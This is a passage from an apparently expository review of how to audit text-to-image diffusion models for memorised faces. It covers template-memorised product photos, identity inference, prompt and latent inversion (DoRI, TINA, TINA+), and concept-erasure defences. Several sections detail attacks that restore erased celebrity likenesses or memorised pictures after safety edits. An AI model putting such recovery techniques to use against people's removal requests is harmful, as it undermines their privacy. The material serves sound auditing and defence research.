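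Results in the full dataset do not differ consistently between ethnic groups. On SDXL-Base, the two measures explained 39% of the variance in reference similarity for Black people and 60% for White people. Yet the classifier separated real from altered names better for Black people than for White people, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.86. It did worst for Asian people, at 0.77. This may be because altering a name can change the ethnicity it suggests, which would make the two sets of faces easier or harder to tell apart for reasons unrelated to memorisation. The dataset is also 74% White and includes only 73 Black people.

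These differences matter more when an auditor uses a threshold to turn scores into matches. If strangers in one group tend to have higher face-match scores with each other than strangers in another group do, a single threshold will produce more false matches in the first group.

There is no standard threshold for a face match. Verma and colleagues used 0.46 to identify people in training pictures, halfway between the highest average score for different people and the lowest for the same person. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether faces could be reconstructed from the vectors of image encoders such as CLIP. They used a threshold of 0.105 with ArcFace, where false matches and false non-matches were equally common. Thandiwe Newton's score of 0.26 would count as a match under the second threshold but not the first.

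### Faces that a name does not reach

FLUX models have a reputation for drawing celebrities poorly. For the actress Casey Wilson, reference similarity was above 0.37 on both SDXL models and below 0.07 on both FLUX models. Alper and colleagues mention that users have speculated that Black Forest Labs replaced the original captions with automatic descriptions or removed people's names from them.

Either step could break the link between a name and a face without removing the face. If a caption changes from "Casey Wilson at a film premiere" to "a smiling woman on a red carpet", the model still trains on her photograph, but without her name. The text encoders might also contribute, because SDXL relies on CLIP, whereas FLUX.1 relies mainly on the text-only T5. A failed name test on FLUX therefore doesn't show whether the model never learned the face or learned it without the name.

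Real people's faces can also appear in generated images when the prompt doesn't name anyone. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, found that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" made Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce the face of a real person.

They trace this to websites that print customers' designs on products. Such a site photographs a model once in a plain T-shirt, then uses software to place thousands of designs on that photograph. The pictures are identical except for the design, and their captions share a phrase such as "unisex T-shirt". A generator trained on many of them can learn to associate the phrase with the photograph, including the person in it. Yarkoni and colleagues call these template-memorised images.

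To find more, they collected 108 product phrases from shopping sites and added descriptions such as "Floral" or "Galaxy". They generated 11,400 pictures, used software to mask the part that holds the design, and looked for pictures nearly identical outside the masked area. They also inspected the pictures by eye and searched the web for the originals. In all, 43 of the phrases produced 67 recognisable templates. Many showed rugs, phone cases and other objects, but several showed real people, one of whom the researchers could identify by name.

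Ordinary users could come across these pictures by accident. The researchers took 35 short prompts from collections of real users' prompts, all containing the same phrases, and 15 produced a known template. Because they selected prompts likely to work, that proportion is not an estimate of how often this happens in normal use.

A template is weaker evidence of a likeness than a new scene, because the model mostly repeats one photograph with a different design. It sometimes also mixes sources, as in one picture that combined a tattoo from one person's photograph with hair from another's. The tattoo might be enough for somebody to recognise its owner.

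The effect was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-schnell and Midjourney 6.1. In one case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a template but still generated a distorted person in the same pose. Yarkoni and colleagues warn that a failed reconstruction does not show that the model no longer retains the picture. George and colleagues give a similar warning about failed attempts to reconstruct faces from encoder vectors, because the outcome depends on the generator and the search budget.

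The people in these product photographs are unlikely to discover the problem by prompting a model with their names. Prompt inversion might reveal it, since an optimised embedding can lead a model to replicate a training picture. In *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) also start from photographs, but they use them to test whether any picture of a person was in the training data rather than to find a prompt. This test, called identity inference, does not require the auditor to have the particular picture used in training.

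The method covers parts of the face, such as the eyes or mouth, adds noise and has the model reconstruct the result. It records the reconstruction error at each timestep, on the theory that errors will be steadier for a familiar face. For a single photograph, the confidence that it was in the training data is

$$C=\frac{1}{1+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(CV_i+|S_i|+\Delta E_i\right)}$$

where $N$ is the number of masks. For each mask, $CV_i$ is the standard deviation of the errors divided by their average, $S_i$ measures how lopsided their distribution is, and $\Delta E_i$ is the average change from one timestep to the next. Steadier errors bring $C$ closer to 1. Identity inference applies the same idea to several photographs of one person.

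Vora and colleagues report 92% success at identity inference on latent diffusion models trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face photographs. The method needs white-box access, and a model trained only on faces is a much easier case than a general text-to-image model. The formula also does not account for some faces being easier to reconstruct than others, so it might wrongly indicate that a person with an ordinary face, photographed in good light, was in the training data.

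Even a correct result would show only that the person's photographs were in the training data. In the imitation-threshold study, people with few named pictures scored close to zero, although the model had trained on some photographs of them.

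## Does an optimised prompt reveal a face or supply it?

Prompt inversion compares the model's predictions with the target photograph at every step, so the optimiser can copy details of the face from the photograph into the prompt. If the model then generates an image of the person, the likeness may come from the model's training, the prompt or both, and the image looks the same in each case.

### The same problem in language models

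Researchers who study what language models know faced this problem earlier. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested whether the language model BERT could complete facts such as the city where Dante was born. Adding a few optimised vectors to the question gave 48.6% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for the best earlier automated prompts. They then optimised prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still got some correct answers. The prompts were optimised on other facts of the same kind, so they could pick up regularities such as the most common answer to each kind of question. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, still called it unclear whether optimised prompts leak new knowledge into a model.

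Image inversion is more exposed to leakage because it optimises the prompt on the same picture it tries to reproduce. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the equivalent case for text in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They optimised soft prompts to make Llama, Meta's openly released language model, output a chosen passage. One soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400. Each character had 94 possible values, so 150 of them contain about 980 bits of information. That information must have come from the prompt, since the model could not have learned a random string.

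### How much a prompt can hold

For Stable Diffusion 1, comparing the size of each possible input with the size of the picture gives a first estimate of the risk.

| What the search adjusts | Size |
|---|---|
| Sixteen typed tokens | About 250 bits |
| One token embedding | 768 numbers |
| Full encoder output | 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers |
| Starting noise (latent inversion) | 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers |
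| *For comparison: the compressed picture* | 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers |

Each token is chosen from a vocabulary of 49,408 entries and so carries 15.6 bits, which gives a sixteen-token prompt about 250 bits. That is ample for singling out one person, but a JPEG photograph of 512 by 512 pixels usually takes hundreds of thousands of bits. If such a prompt produces a detailed portrait, the model must have supplied nearly all of the detail. The full encoder output, by contrast, contains enough numbers in principle to hold the whole picture.

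These counts alone can't show whether a prompt reveals a face or supplies it, because they don't measure what the network does with its input. A network that ignored its prompt would draw the same pictures however many numbers the prompt contained. Many of the 59,136 numbers may have little effect, and perhaps no combination of them produces a given face. A short prompt can retrieve a face the model has learned, but it might also select a similar one from the many faces the model can invent. To find out how much a search can supply, researchers have to run it on pictures the model has not learned.

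### Recovering memorised pictures

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, did this as part of a study of memorised training pictures. They used 500 captions known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of these, 112 make the model reproduce a training picture almost exactly, and the other 388 make it reproduce only part of one, as with the T-shirt photographs that Yarkoni and colleagues found.

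The study tested two methods that try to remove memorised pictures by pruning (setting selected weights to zero). NeMo prunes cross-attention neurons that respond unusually strongly to the captions. Wanda prunes 1% of the weights in another set of layers, choosing those that contribute most when the model processes the captions. After pruning with either method, the original captions rarely reproduce the pictures.

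Kowalczuk and colleagues then searched for other inputs that would reproduce the memorised picture. Their method, DoRI (Discovery of Retained Images), starts from the encoder output for the original caption and adjusts all 59,136 numbers in it to lower the diffusion loss on that picture. It draws new noise and a new timestep at every step, so the result has to work from any starting noise. After 50 steps, they generated ten pictures from different seeds. They counted the target as recovered if at least one picture scored above 0.7 for similarity to it on SSCD, a network that detects copied images.

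For the 112 closely copied pictures, DoRI raised the share recovered from 20% to 99% after pruning with NeMo, and from 0% to 72% after pruning with Wanda. Pruning had broken the link between the caption and the picture, but other inputs could still produce the picture. Results were similar for 32 memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion 2, where DoRI recovered all of them after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

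These results alone do not rule out the possibility that DoRI supplied the pictures. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore ran the search on 100 COCO photographs that the model had not memorised. After 1,000 steps, it had reproduced all of them almost perfectly. A search over the encoder output can make this model draw an arbitrary photograph, as expected from the parameter counts.

### Why the number of steps matters

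Memorised pictures differed from the others in how quickly the search succeeded. The table shows the share of pictures recovered after different numbers of steps.

| Steps | Memorised, after NeMo | Memorised, after Wanda | Not memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

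The headline results for 50 steps differ slightly, with 72% for Wanda and 0% for pictures that were not memorised.

At 50 steps, the search recovered memorised pictures after Wanda pruning about 36 times as often as non-memorised ones. At 150 steps, the ratio was below 4. With 1,000 steps it would be about 1, because the search succeeds on everything, so eventual success is no evidence that the model had memorised a picture. Success within 50 steps is fairly strong evidence that it had.

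A plausible explanation is that the prompt only has to point to a memorised picture, but has to describe any other picture in detail. The lengths of the optimised embeddings fit this explanation, since they stayed low for memorised pictures and rose sharply for the others.

However, limiting the length did not prevent false positives. Encoder outputs for ordinary captions have a length of about 250, and the researchers found that real tokens could produce lengths from about 220 to 280. Reproducing pictures that were not memorised took about 500 steps without a limit, 2,000 when the length was kept below 280, and 10,000 when it was kept below 220. Memorised pictures still needed no more than 50 steps under the stricter limit.

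The safe number of steps is less clear than Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest. They write that false positives begin only after 500 steps, yet a quarter of the pictures in their control group had passed the test by step 150. Step 500 seems to be when the average similarity exceeds 0.7. They also appear to have run the control on the original model, not the pruned ones, so pruning could explain some of the difference in speed.

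Even at 50 steps, the search had supplied considerable resemblance to the target. For pictures that were not memorised, average similarity to the target had risen from 0.17 to 0.48. That is below the threshold for a copy, but a face matcher with its own threshold might register a match after fewer or more steps than SSCD does.

The number of steps needed also depends on the settings. DoRI used a learning rate of 0.1 and averaged the loss over batches of eight. When it started from random numbers, one step recovered none of the pictures after NeMo, compared with 73% when it started from the caption. By ten steps, both starting points gave 79%, and the choice hardly mattered after that. For one picture, all 100 random starting points tested led to a copy within 50 steps. This is encouraging for portraits with no known caption, although a fair comparison still requires the same kind of starting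 point for every picture.

Other measures of effort can fail to distinguish material a model has learned from material it has not. Chen and colleagues counted how many soft tokens they needed to elicit facts about fictional authors from Llama 2. The original model, which had never seen the facts, needed an average of 3.07, and a version trained on them needed 2.95. Seven versions that were trained on the facts and then underwent unlearning, which is meant to remove them, averaged between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 steps before doubling the number of tokens, so the token counts would not have reflected any difference in speed within those steps.

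Chen and colleagues suggest that hard prompts might be better for audits because they are weaker, but a weaker search also misses more. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried to recover the pruned pictures with the hard-prompt method GCG, using the diffusion loss, and recovered none of them, although DoRI had shown that the model could still generate most of them. A failed hard-prompt search is therefore poor evidence that a model can no longer generate a picture.

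DoRI's own test can give a negative result. After the researchers retrained the whole model to generate something else from the embeddings DoRI had found, a new search recovered only 2% of the memorised pictures. However, they had trained the model against the same kind of search, so this test was not fully independent.

The contrast was weaker for pictures the model had only partly memorised. 50 steps recovered the foreground in 35% of them after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, compared with 7% of pictures that were not memorised.

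### Searching for the noise instead

Another line of research leaves the prompt empty and searches for the starting noise instead. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this to models after concept erasure. They reasoned that erasure mostly breaks the link between text and images, so a test without text might detect what the model retains of the concept.

Like Dual Inversion, TINA runs the sampler backwards from the target's latent, $z_0$, to a starting noise, $z_T$. Each latent along the way must satisfy

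$$z_t=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;z_{t-1}+C_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $C_t$ is a number that depends only on the noise schedule. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. Standard inversion avoids this difficulty by giving the network $z_{t-1}$ instead, which introduces a small error at every step. TINA starts from that estimate and uses 25 gradient steps to bring the two sides of the equation closer together. It does this at each of 50 noise levels, then runs the sampler forwards from the resulting noise.

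TINA restored Van Gogh's style in 44% to 80% of cases on eight erased models. Xiang and colleagues called such reconstructions "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists, but they had not tried the method on a model without that knowledge.

A few months later, in the follow-up study *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced Stable Diffusion's U-Net with an untrained one that had random weights. They used 50 targets for Taylor Swift and 50 for Van Gogh's style, then used an automatic classifier to check whether each reconstruction showed Swift or the style.

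| Search on a U-Net with random weights | Taylor Swift | Van Gogh style |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 86% | 48% |
| TINA | 88% | 60% |
| TINA, starting from a partly noised latent | 60% | 28% |
| TINA+, which adds an energy penalty | 0% | 0% |

This undermines part of the earlier evidence. TINA's lowest score for Van Gogh's style was 44%, on a model treated with the STEREO erasure method. The earlier paper took this as a sign that much of the style remained, but a network that had learned nothing scored 60%.

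The equation suggests how a random network can reconstruct a portrait. Suppose a network always predicted zero noise. The second term would vanish, and each backward step would only shrink the latent a little. After the last step,

$$z_T=\sqrt{\alpha_T}\;z_0$$

This is a very faint copy of the original, not noise. Running the sampler forwards scales it back up by the same factors and returns the portrait. A random network does not predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues found that its latents shrank in much the same way.

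### The energy penalty

TINA+ discourages this shrinkage. It measures the squared length of the latent, which the researchers call its energy, and compares it with the average energy of the same picture after ordinary noising:

$$m_t=\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\alpha_t)D,\qquad r_t=\frac{\lVert z_t\rVert^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

$D$ is the number of entries in the latent, 16,384, and $v_t$ is the variance of the energy under ordinary noising. The score $r_t$ therefore gives the difference in standard deviations. The search adds a penalty of $(-r_t-10)^2$ only when the energy is more than ten standard deviations too low.

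At the highest noise level, the expected energy is close to 16,384 and the standard deviation is about 181. The penalty begins at roughly 14,570. The faint copy in the example above has almost no energy, so its energy would be about 90 standard deviations below the expected value.

TINA+ also skips the lowest tenth of the noise levels, where the backward steps are least stable, by adding random noise to the target directly. As the table shows, this reduced false positives on the random network, but only the penalty eliminated them.

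The penalty made little difference on erased models. For Van Gogh's style, the success rate across the eight models averaged 69.5% with TINA and 66.8% with TINA+. For pictures of a tench, a fish that researchers often use to test erasure, both methods averaged 72% on the five models they had in common. TINA+ removed the false positives on the random network while keeping nearly all the successes on trained ones.

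Xiang and colleagues also tested three celebrities on models treated with STEREO or with ESD, an earlier erasure method. The table compares TINA+ with the best of five attacks that search for a prompt.

| Celebrity | ESD, best prompt attack | ESD, TINA+ | STEREO, best prompt attack | STEREO, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 98% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Elon Musk | 100% | 98% | 0% | 46% |
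| Adam Lambert | 92% | 94% | 0% | 64% |

Xiang and colleagues take the STEREO results as evidence that the model retains the celebrities' faces even though no prompt produces them. But the faces could instead have come from the recovered noise, as in any latent inversion. The energy penalty depends only on the length of the latent, and noise of the right length can still contain traces of a portrait.

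A random network is too weak a control to show whether the prompt reveals a face or supplies it, because it hasn't been trained on eyes, skin or lighting, let alone Taylor Swift. The erased models can still render eyes, skin and lighting, which may be enough to turn a trace of a face into a convincing portrait. A better control would be a model trained without images of the person, or the same model tested on portraits of people absent from its training data, but Xiang and colleagues tested neither.

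The choice of targets makes it harder to tell whether an optimised prompt reveals a face or supplies it. The targets were celebrity portraits generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and only those that the celebrity detector recognised were kept. The erased models are modified versions of that generator, so they may reproduce its pictures more easily than ordinary photographs. The detector also recognises only a fixed list of celebrities, so it could not be used to test portraits of private people.

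An earlier study, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024), did compare its targets with ordinary photographs. The researchers inverted pictures of erased concepts, such as churches and parachutes, and photographs from COCO. They then measured how far each group's recovered noise was from typical random noise, and divided the erased concept's distance by that of the photographs. A ratio of 1 means the noise is equally plausible for both. The highest ratio was 2.49, and many ratios were close to the original model's.

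Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased models still "remember" the concepts. They define memory as the ability to generate a picture, whether the model learned it in training or can produce it by generalising. By that definition, a model could "remember" a stranger who was not in its training data. A ratio near 1 means that the model handles a church as well as an ordinary photograph, such as a stranger's portrait.

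### From copying a picture to depicting a person

DoRI and TINA+ both use controls when testing whether a search can recover one particular picture, and tests for faces need them too. A search for somebody's likeness needs to be repeated with the same settings for people who cannot have been in the model's training data. A quick success is informative only if the searches for those people take longer.

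The 50-step limit does not apply to likenesses, because it is based on copies of whole pictures in one model. SSCD compares entire images, so it could miss a good likeness in a new scene, or accept an image that copies the clothes and background but changes the face.

Closely copied pictures are also an unusually easy case. A model may learn to depict an actor from hundreds of different photographs without memorising any of them. The nearest comparison in the DoRI study is with pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from ordinary captions. Although the model could already produce these pictures, the search needed about 200 steps to find an embedding that reproduced them reliably. Stopping at 50 steps could therefore miss people the model can depict, but by 150 steps the search had also succeeded for a quarter of the pictures in the control group.

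The gap between known and unknown people may also be smaller than the gap between memorised and other pictures. COCO photographs vary widely, whereas faces have much in common. The Celeb Basis experiments produced fairly stable faces for strangers by adjusting only 1,024 weights, so a search may need far fewer steps to find a stranger's face than to reproduce a street scene. None of these studies measured how many steps it takes to find a stranger's face.

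Neither DoRI nor TINA+ shows that a person can appear in a new scene. DoRI's embedding fills all 77 positions of the encoder output, which leaves no room to add a phrase such as "riding a bicycle". TINA+ uses an empty prompt and a starting noise that already fixes the composition. Textual Inversion's placeholder can go into a new sentence, which makes it easier to rule out a copy of one photograph. But a new scene does not show whether the face came from the model or the optimised vector, since a vector optimised on photographs of someone absent from the model's training data can also place that person in new scenes.

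## Testing models after a person has been removed

When a person objects that a model can generate their likeness, the developer may edit the model and say the likeness has been removed. The usual evidence is that prompting with the person's name now produces someone else. Inversion is a stricter test because it searches for any input that still produces the likeness. In 2023, researchers found that embeddings learned on an edited model could often make it generate the concept that was supposed to have been removed.

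### What erasure changes

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, divide the methods that edit a model's weights into two groups. Output-based methods retrain the image network so that its noise prediction for the erased name matches its earlier prediction for a neutral phrase such as "a man". Attention-based methods edit only the cross-attention matrices, which turn the encoder output into keys and values:

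$$\min_{W'}\;\lVert W'\tau(c_e)-W\tau(c_a)\rVert_2^2+\lVert W'\tau(c_p)-W\tau(c_p)\rVert_2^2$$

$W$ is the old matrix, $W'$ is the new one, and $\tau$ is the text encoder. The first term makes the erased name $c_e$ act like the neutral phrase $c_a$. The second keeps the response to another concept, $c_p$, unchanged.

A blocked name is weak evidence that the face is gone, because this formula constrains the new matrix only for the vectors that the name and the protected concepts produce. Other vectors may still lead to the same face, and the rest of the image network does not change. Using an unedited model, Pham and colleagues tested how far a concept extends beyond its name by adding random noise to the encoder output for a church photograph. At a noise ratio of 0.3, a classifier still ranked "church" among its top five guesses for 91% of the pictures.

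Other methods edit the text encoder. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain it until a second network struggles to distinguish the vectors for prompts that contain the concept from those for matched neutral prompts. They prove that

$$R_{\text{concept}}\le R_{\text{neutral}}+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}$$

where each $R$ is the probability that a prompt of that kind produces the concept, and $d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how well the best classifier of a given type can separate the two sets of vectors. If no such classifier can separate them, naming a person is no more likely to produce their face than a neutral prompt.

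The guarantee covers typed prompts like those in the two sets, not vectors that a search has optimised. TEA does not change the image network, which keeps whatever it learned about the face. A search over the encoder output, such as DoRI, would bypass the edited encoder.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, change the image network more directly. They pair each picture of a person with an edited copy that has a different face. They then add noise to the original and train the network to predict

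$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

where $z_t$ is the noised original and $z^{\text{ref}}$ is the latent of the edited copy. Removing this "noise" leads to the copy instead of the original. Training uses both the picture's own prompt and an empty prompt.

In a test on Van Gogh's style, training with the empty prompt provided most of the protection against recovery. TINA+, the text-free search for starting noise, recovered the style in 66% of cases after training with the picture's prompt alone, and in 2% after training with the empty prompt alone. When training used both prompts, TINA+ recovered the style in 46% of cases if training changed only the cross-attention keys and values, and in 2% if it changed the whole cross-attention layers.

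### Words, learned embeddings and recovered noise

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of input on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with concepts erased: text prompts, embeddings learned from pictures with Textual Inversion, and latents inverted to recover their starting noise. The benchmark covers three erasure methods. ESD steers the noise prediction away from the concept, UCE edits cross-attention with a formula like the one above, and Receler trains small added components to withstand adversarial prompts, which are optimised to bring the concept back.

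In the white-box condition, Weng and colleagues computed the embedding or noise on the erased model itself. In the black-box condition, they computed it on the original model and then gave it to the erased one. The black-box condition assumes more access than ordinary black-box testing, because the tester needs the original model's weights and a way to submit vectors or noise.

The researchers erased ten categories, including cats, ships and trucks, and used an object detector to check whether they reappeared. The table shows the percentage of pictures that contained the erased object. Before erasure, the object appeared in 96.1% of the original model's pictures when the prompt named it.

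| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, black-box, from slightly altered pictures | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Inverted latent with empty prompt, white-box | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
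| Inverted latent with empty prompt, black-box | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

Receler's training against adversarial prompts also gave it some protection against learned embeddings, but almost none against inverted latents, which can themselves encode the object. When Weng and colleagues recovered the noise with Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead, the versions of 1.4 with the object erased still generated it in 78% to 90% of images.

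The original model could generate all ten categories, so the benchmark has no negative control. Its rates also cannot be used to predict how often a person's face would return, because a picture of any cat counts as a success, while a likeness has to show one particular person.

### Several vectors for one concept

In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) studied why learned embeddings survive erasure. They erased a concept, used Textual Inversion to find a new vector that restored it, erased that vector too, and repeated the process.

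Erasing one vector also disabled others that pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. The vector they found in the next round had a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a concept corresponds to a subspace, meaning all the combinations of several vectors, and not to a single direction. To test this, they compared each later vector $x$ with its projection onto the subspace of the earlier ones:

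$$c=\cos\!\big(x,\;S(S^{T}S)^{-1}S^{T}x\big)$$

The columns of $S$ are the earlier vectors. With three or more of them, the average similarity exceeded 0.6, so erasing three together should also disable most later vectors. The results fit this prediction. A new search restored the concept in 85.32% of cases after two vectors were erased together, but in only 3.21% after three were erased.

For the first four rounds, the learned vectors still produced pictures with clear traces of every concept. By the fifth, the celebrities and Van Gogh's style seemed to have disappeared, while some objects and characters remained partly visible. These results were judged by looking at example pictures, not with a face matcher. Repeated erasure also lowers overall image quality, which may partly explain why the faces faded.

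An audit that runs one inversion can therefore miss other vectors that generate the same person. SuMa's erasure method maps the whole subspace of such vectors onto vectors from an early stage of Textual Inversion, when a vector for a particular celebrity still produces a generic person.

### Showing the model part of the picture

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that steer a model away from a concept from those that destroy its ability to generate the concept. They tested ten objects and three art styles, but no people. They gave the erased models learned embeddings and also images that the original model had partly generated. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts when the model received ordinary prompts.

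| Method | Learned embedding (%) | Picture finished after 10 of 50 steps (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD, wider U-Net edit | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept to be erased better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The resulting model resisted Textual Inversion, but when Lu and colleagues masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and had it fill the gap, it produced a recognisable version of the painting. Models erased with STEREO or gradient ascent filled such gaps with little that resembled the erased concept.

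Testing a model by having it fill a gap in a picture can also mislead, because the visible part gives the model clues. It might continue the brushstrokes in a Van Gogh painting without having learned his style. If an auditor hid only a person's eyes, the model could infer a plausible pair from the rest of the face.

Rusanovsky and colleagues showed how much a strong probe can reconstruct by itself. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the jumbled image on a model from which churches had been erased. After they put the reconstructed patches back in order, the picture's CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% below that of the original. But a classifier's confidence that the picture showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

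The model is very unlikely to have learned that arrangement of patches, so a recognisable reconstruction of a picture does not prove that the model learned what the picture shows. Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may seem too powerful for the task, but reply that their measures still distinguished the jumbled picture from ordinary ones. Its recovered noise was less probable, and its reconstruction had a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, compared with at least 25 for typical pictures of erased concepts. These figures correspond to typical pixel errors of about 18% and 6% of the full brightness range.

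The reply is based on one shuffled picture. Telling a shuffled picture from a normal photograph is far easier than telling a stranger's portrait from a celebrity's.

They also found at least ten distinct starting noises that reproduce each of several erased pictures, and suggest that complete erasure may be intractable. This could also mean that starting noise can encode almost any picture in many ways.

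### Which defences hold for people

Nguyen and colleagues used an automatic celebrity detector to test the erasure of David Beckham, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table also gives the FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Returned with learned embedding (%) | Returned with prompt search (%) | FID |
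|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91 | 86 | 17.0 |
| MACE | 89 | 65 | 16.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 87 | 79 | 18.2 |
| RACE | 78 | 47 | 24.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 77 | 52 | 17.5 |
| SuMa | 9 | 18 | 17.9 |
| STEREO | 2 | 3 | 26.3 |

All these methods blocked the typed names in at least 94% of cases, so a name test would hardly have distinguished them. RACE and AdvUnlearn train against searches over existing tokens, which protected objects and styles well but celebrities much less. SuMa preserved image quality far better than STEREO, but the learned-embedding figure of 9% may be too low, because two of the paper's tables disagree about Musk and the separate results for the three celebrities average about 12%. Nguyen and colleagues also count any rate below 20% as a defeated attack, a lenient threshold for a method meant to protect someone from unwanted pictures.

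When SuMa changed only the cross-attention weights, embeddings learned on the edited model restored the three celebrities in 57% to 73% of cases but did not work on the original model. This result was specific to celebrities. An auditor who tests an edited model only with embeddings from the original could therefore miss a face that the edited model can still generate.

The VisualErase study compared defences for Taylor Swift, again with a celebrity detector.

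| Test | Original | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed name (%) | 100 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of five prompt searches (%) | 100 | 98 | 0 | 8 |
| Learned embedding (%) | 84 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| TINA+ (%) | 100 | 96 | 94 | 6 |
| FID (lower is better) | 14.0 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| Match to prompt (higher is better) | 26.6 | 26.5 | 24.6 | 26.7 |

Whether ESD appears to have removed a person can depend on the tester's access to the model. In the earlier TINA+ study by Xiang and colleagues, prompt searches without access to the erased model's weights recovered a celebrity in at most 12% of cases, while searches with that access usually succeeded.

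The detector identified eight pictures from the prompt searches on VisualErase as Swift. Xiang and colleagues saw no recognisable likeness in any of them, so the method may work better than the table suggests. However, they did not use independent raters for this check.

The recovered noise may again account for STEREO's 94% under TINA+, but VisualErase's 6% does show that the edited network turns such noise into her face less readily. The same team developed VisualErase and TINA+, and VisualErase trains with the empty prompt that TINA+ uses, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

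Pham and colleagues tried another probe on models from which ten celebrities had been erased. It adds extra noise during generation, which can push the model off the path it learned. A vision-language model rated how closely the images resembled the celebrities, from 0 to 100. For an output-based method called AP, the average rose from 13.6 with ordinary generation to 39.6 with the extra noise. When they retrained AP with the names in varied contexts, such as "Henry Cavill waving", the averages were 6.1 and 14.9. UCE scored only 2.0 with the extra noise, although it had done poorly against the same kind of probe in Lu and colleagues' tests on objects and styles.

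### The cost to other people's faces

FID and prompt match are weak measures of whether a model can still draw other people, because both are usually computed on captions of everyday scenes. Farashah and colleagues measured this directly by erasing one, five or ten celebrities and testing 100 others. The others were recognisable in 89.8% of the original model's pictures. With TEA, this fell to 89.7% after one celebrity was erased and 82.6% after ten, while fewer than 1% of pictures of the erased people were still recognisable.

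GLoCE, which adds a separate component for each erased person, was better at preserving people who had not been erased. It left 5.2% of pictures of the erased people recognisable after five or ten erasures, and it slows generation by about 20%. A white-box prompt search succeeded against it in 38% of cases, compared with 4% for TEA. Several rival methods scored well partly because their pictures often contained no face. A detector counts such a picture as a successful erasure, even though the user may have asked for a portrait of somebody else.

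The damage was greater in Pham and colleagues' experiment, which erased ten celebrities and tested 15 other subjects. With AP, the other subjects' average resemblance score was only 15.0, but training with varied contexts raised it to 51.2. A method called ACE kept their score at 76.7 but left the erased people at 29.5, the highest of the five methods tested. Varied contexts reduced the erased people's score to 13.5 and barely affected the other subjects. With UCE, however, varied contexts lowered the other subjects' score from 31.4 to 24.4.

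Some 2026 papers check how erasing one person affects pictures of others, but they don't measure the faces closely. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that after its method erased Bruce Lee, pictures of Tom Cruise had an FID of 5.89, compared with 13.11 for an earlier method. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it could miss a small change that makes Cruise harder to recognise. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) checks four other celebrities with the same kind of celebrity detector.

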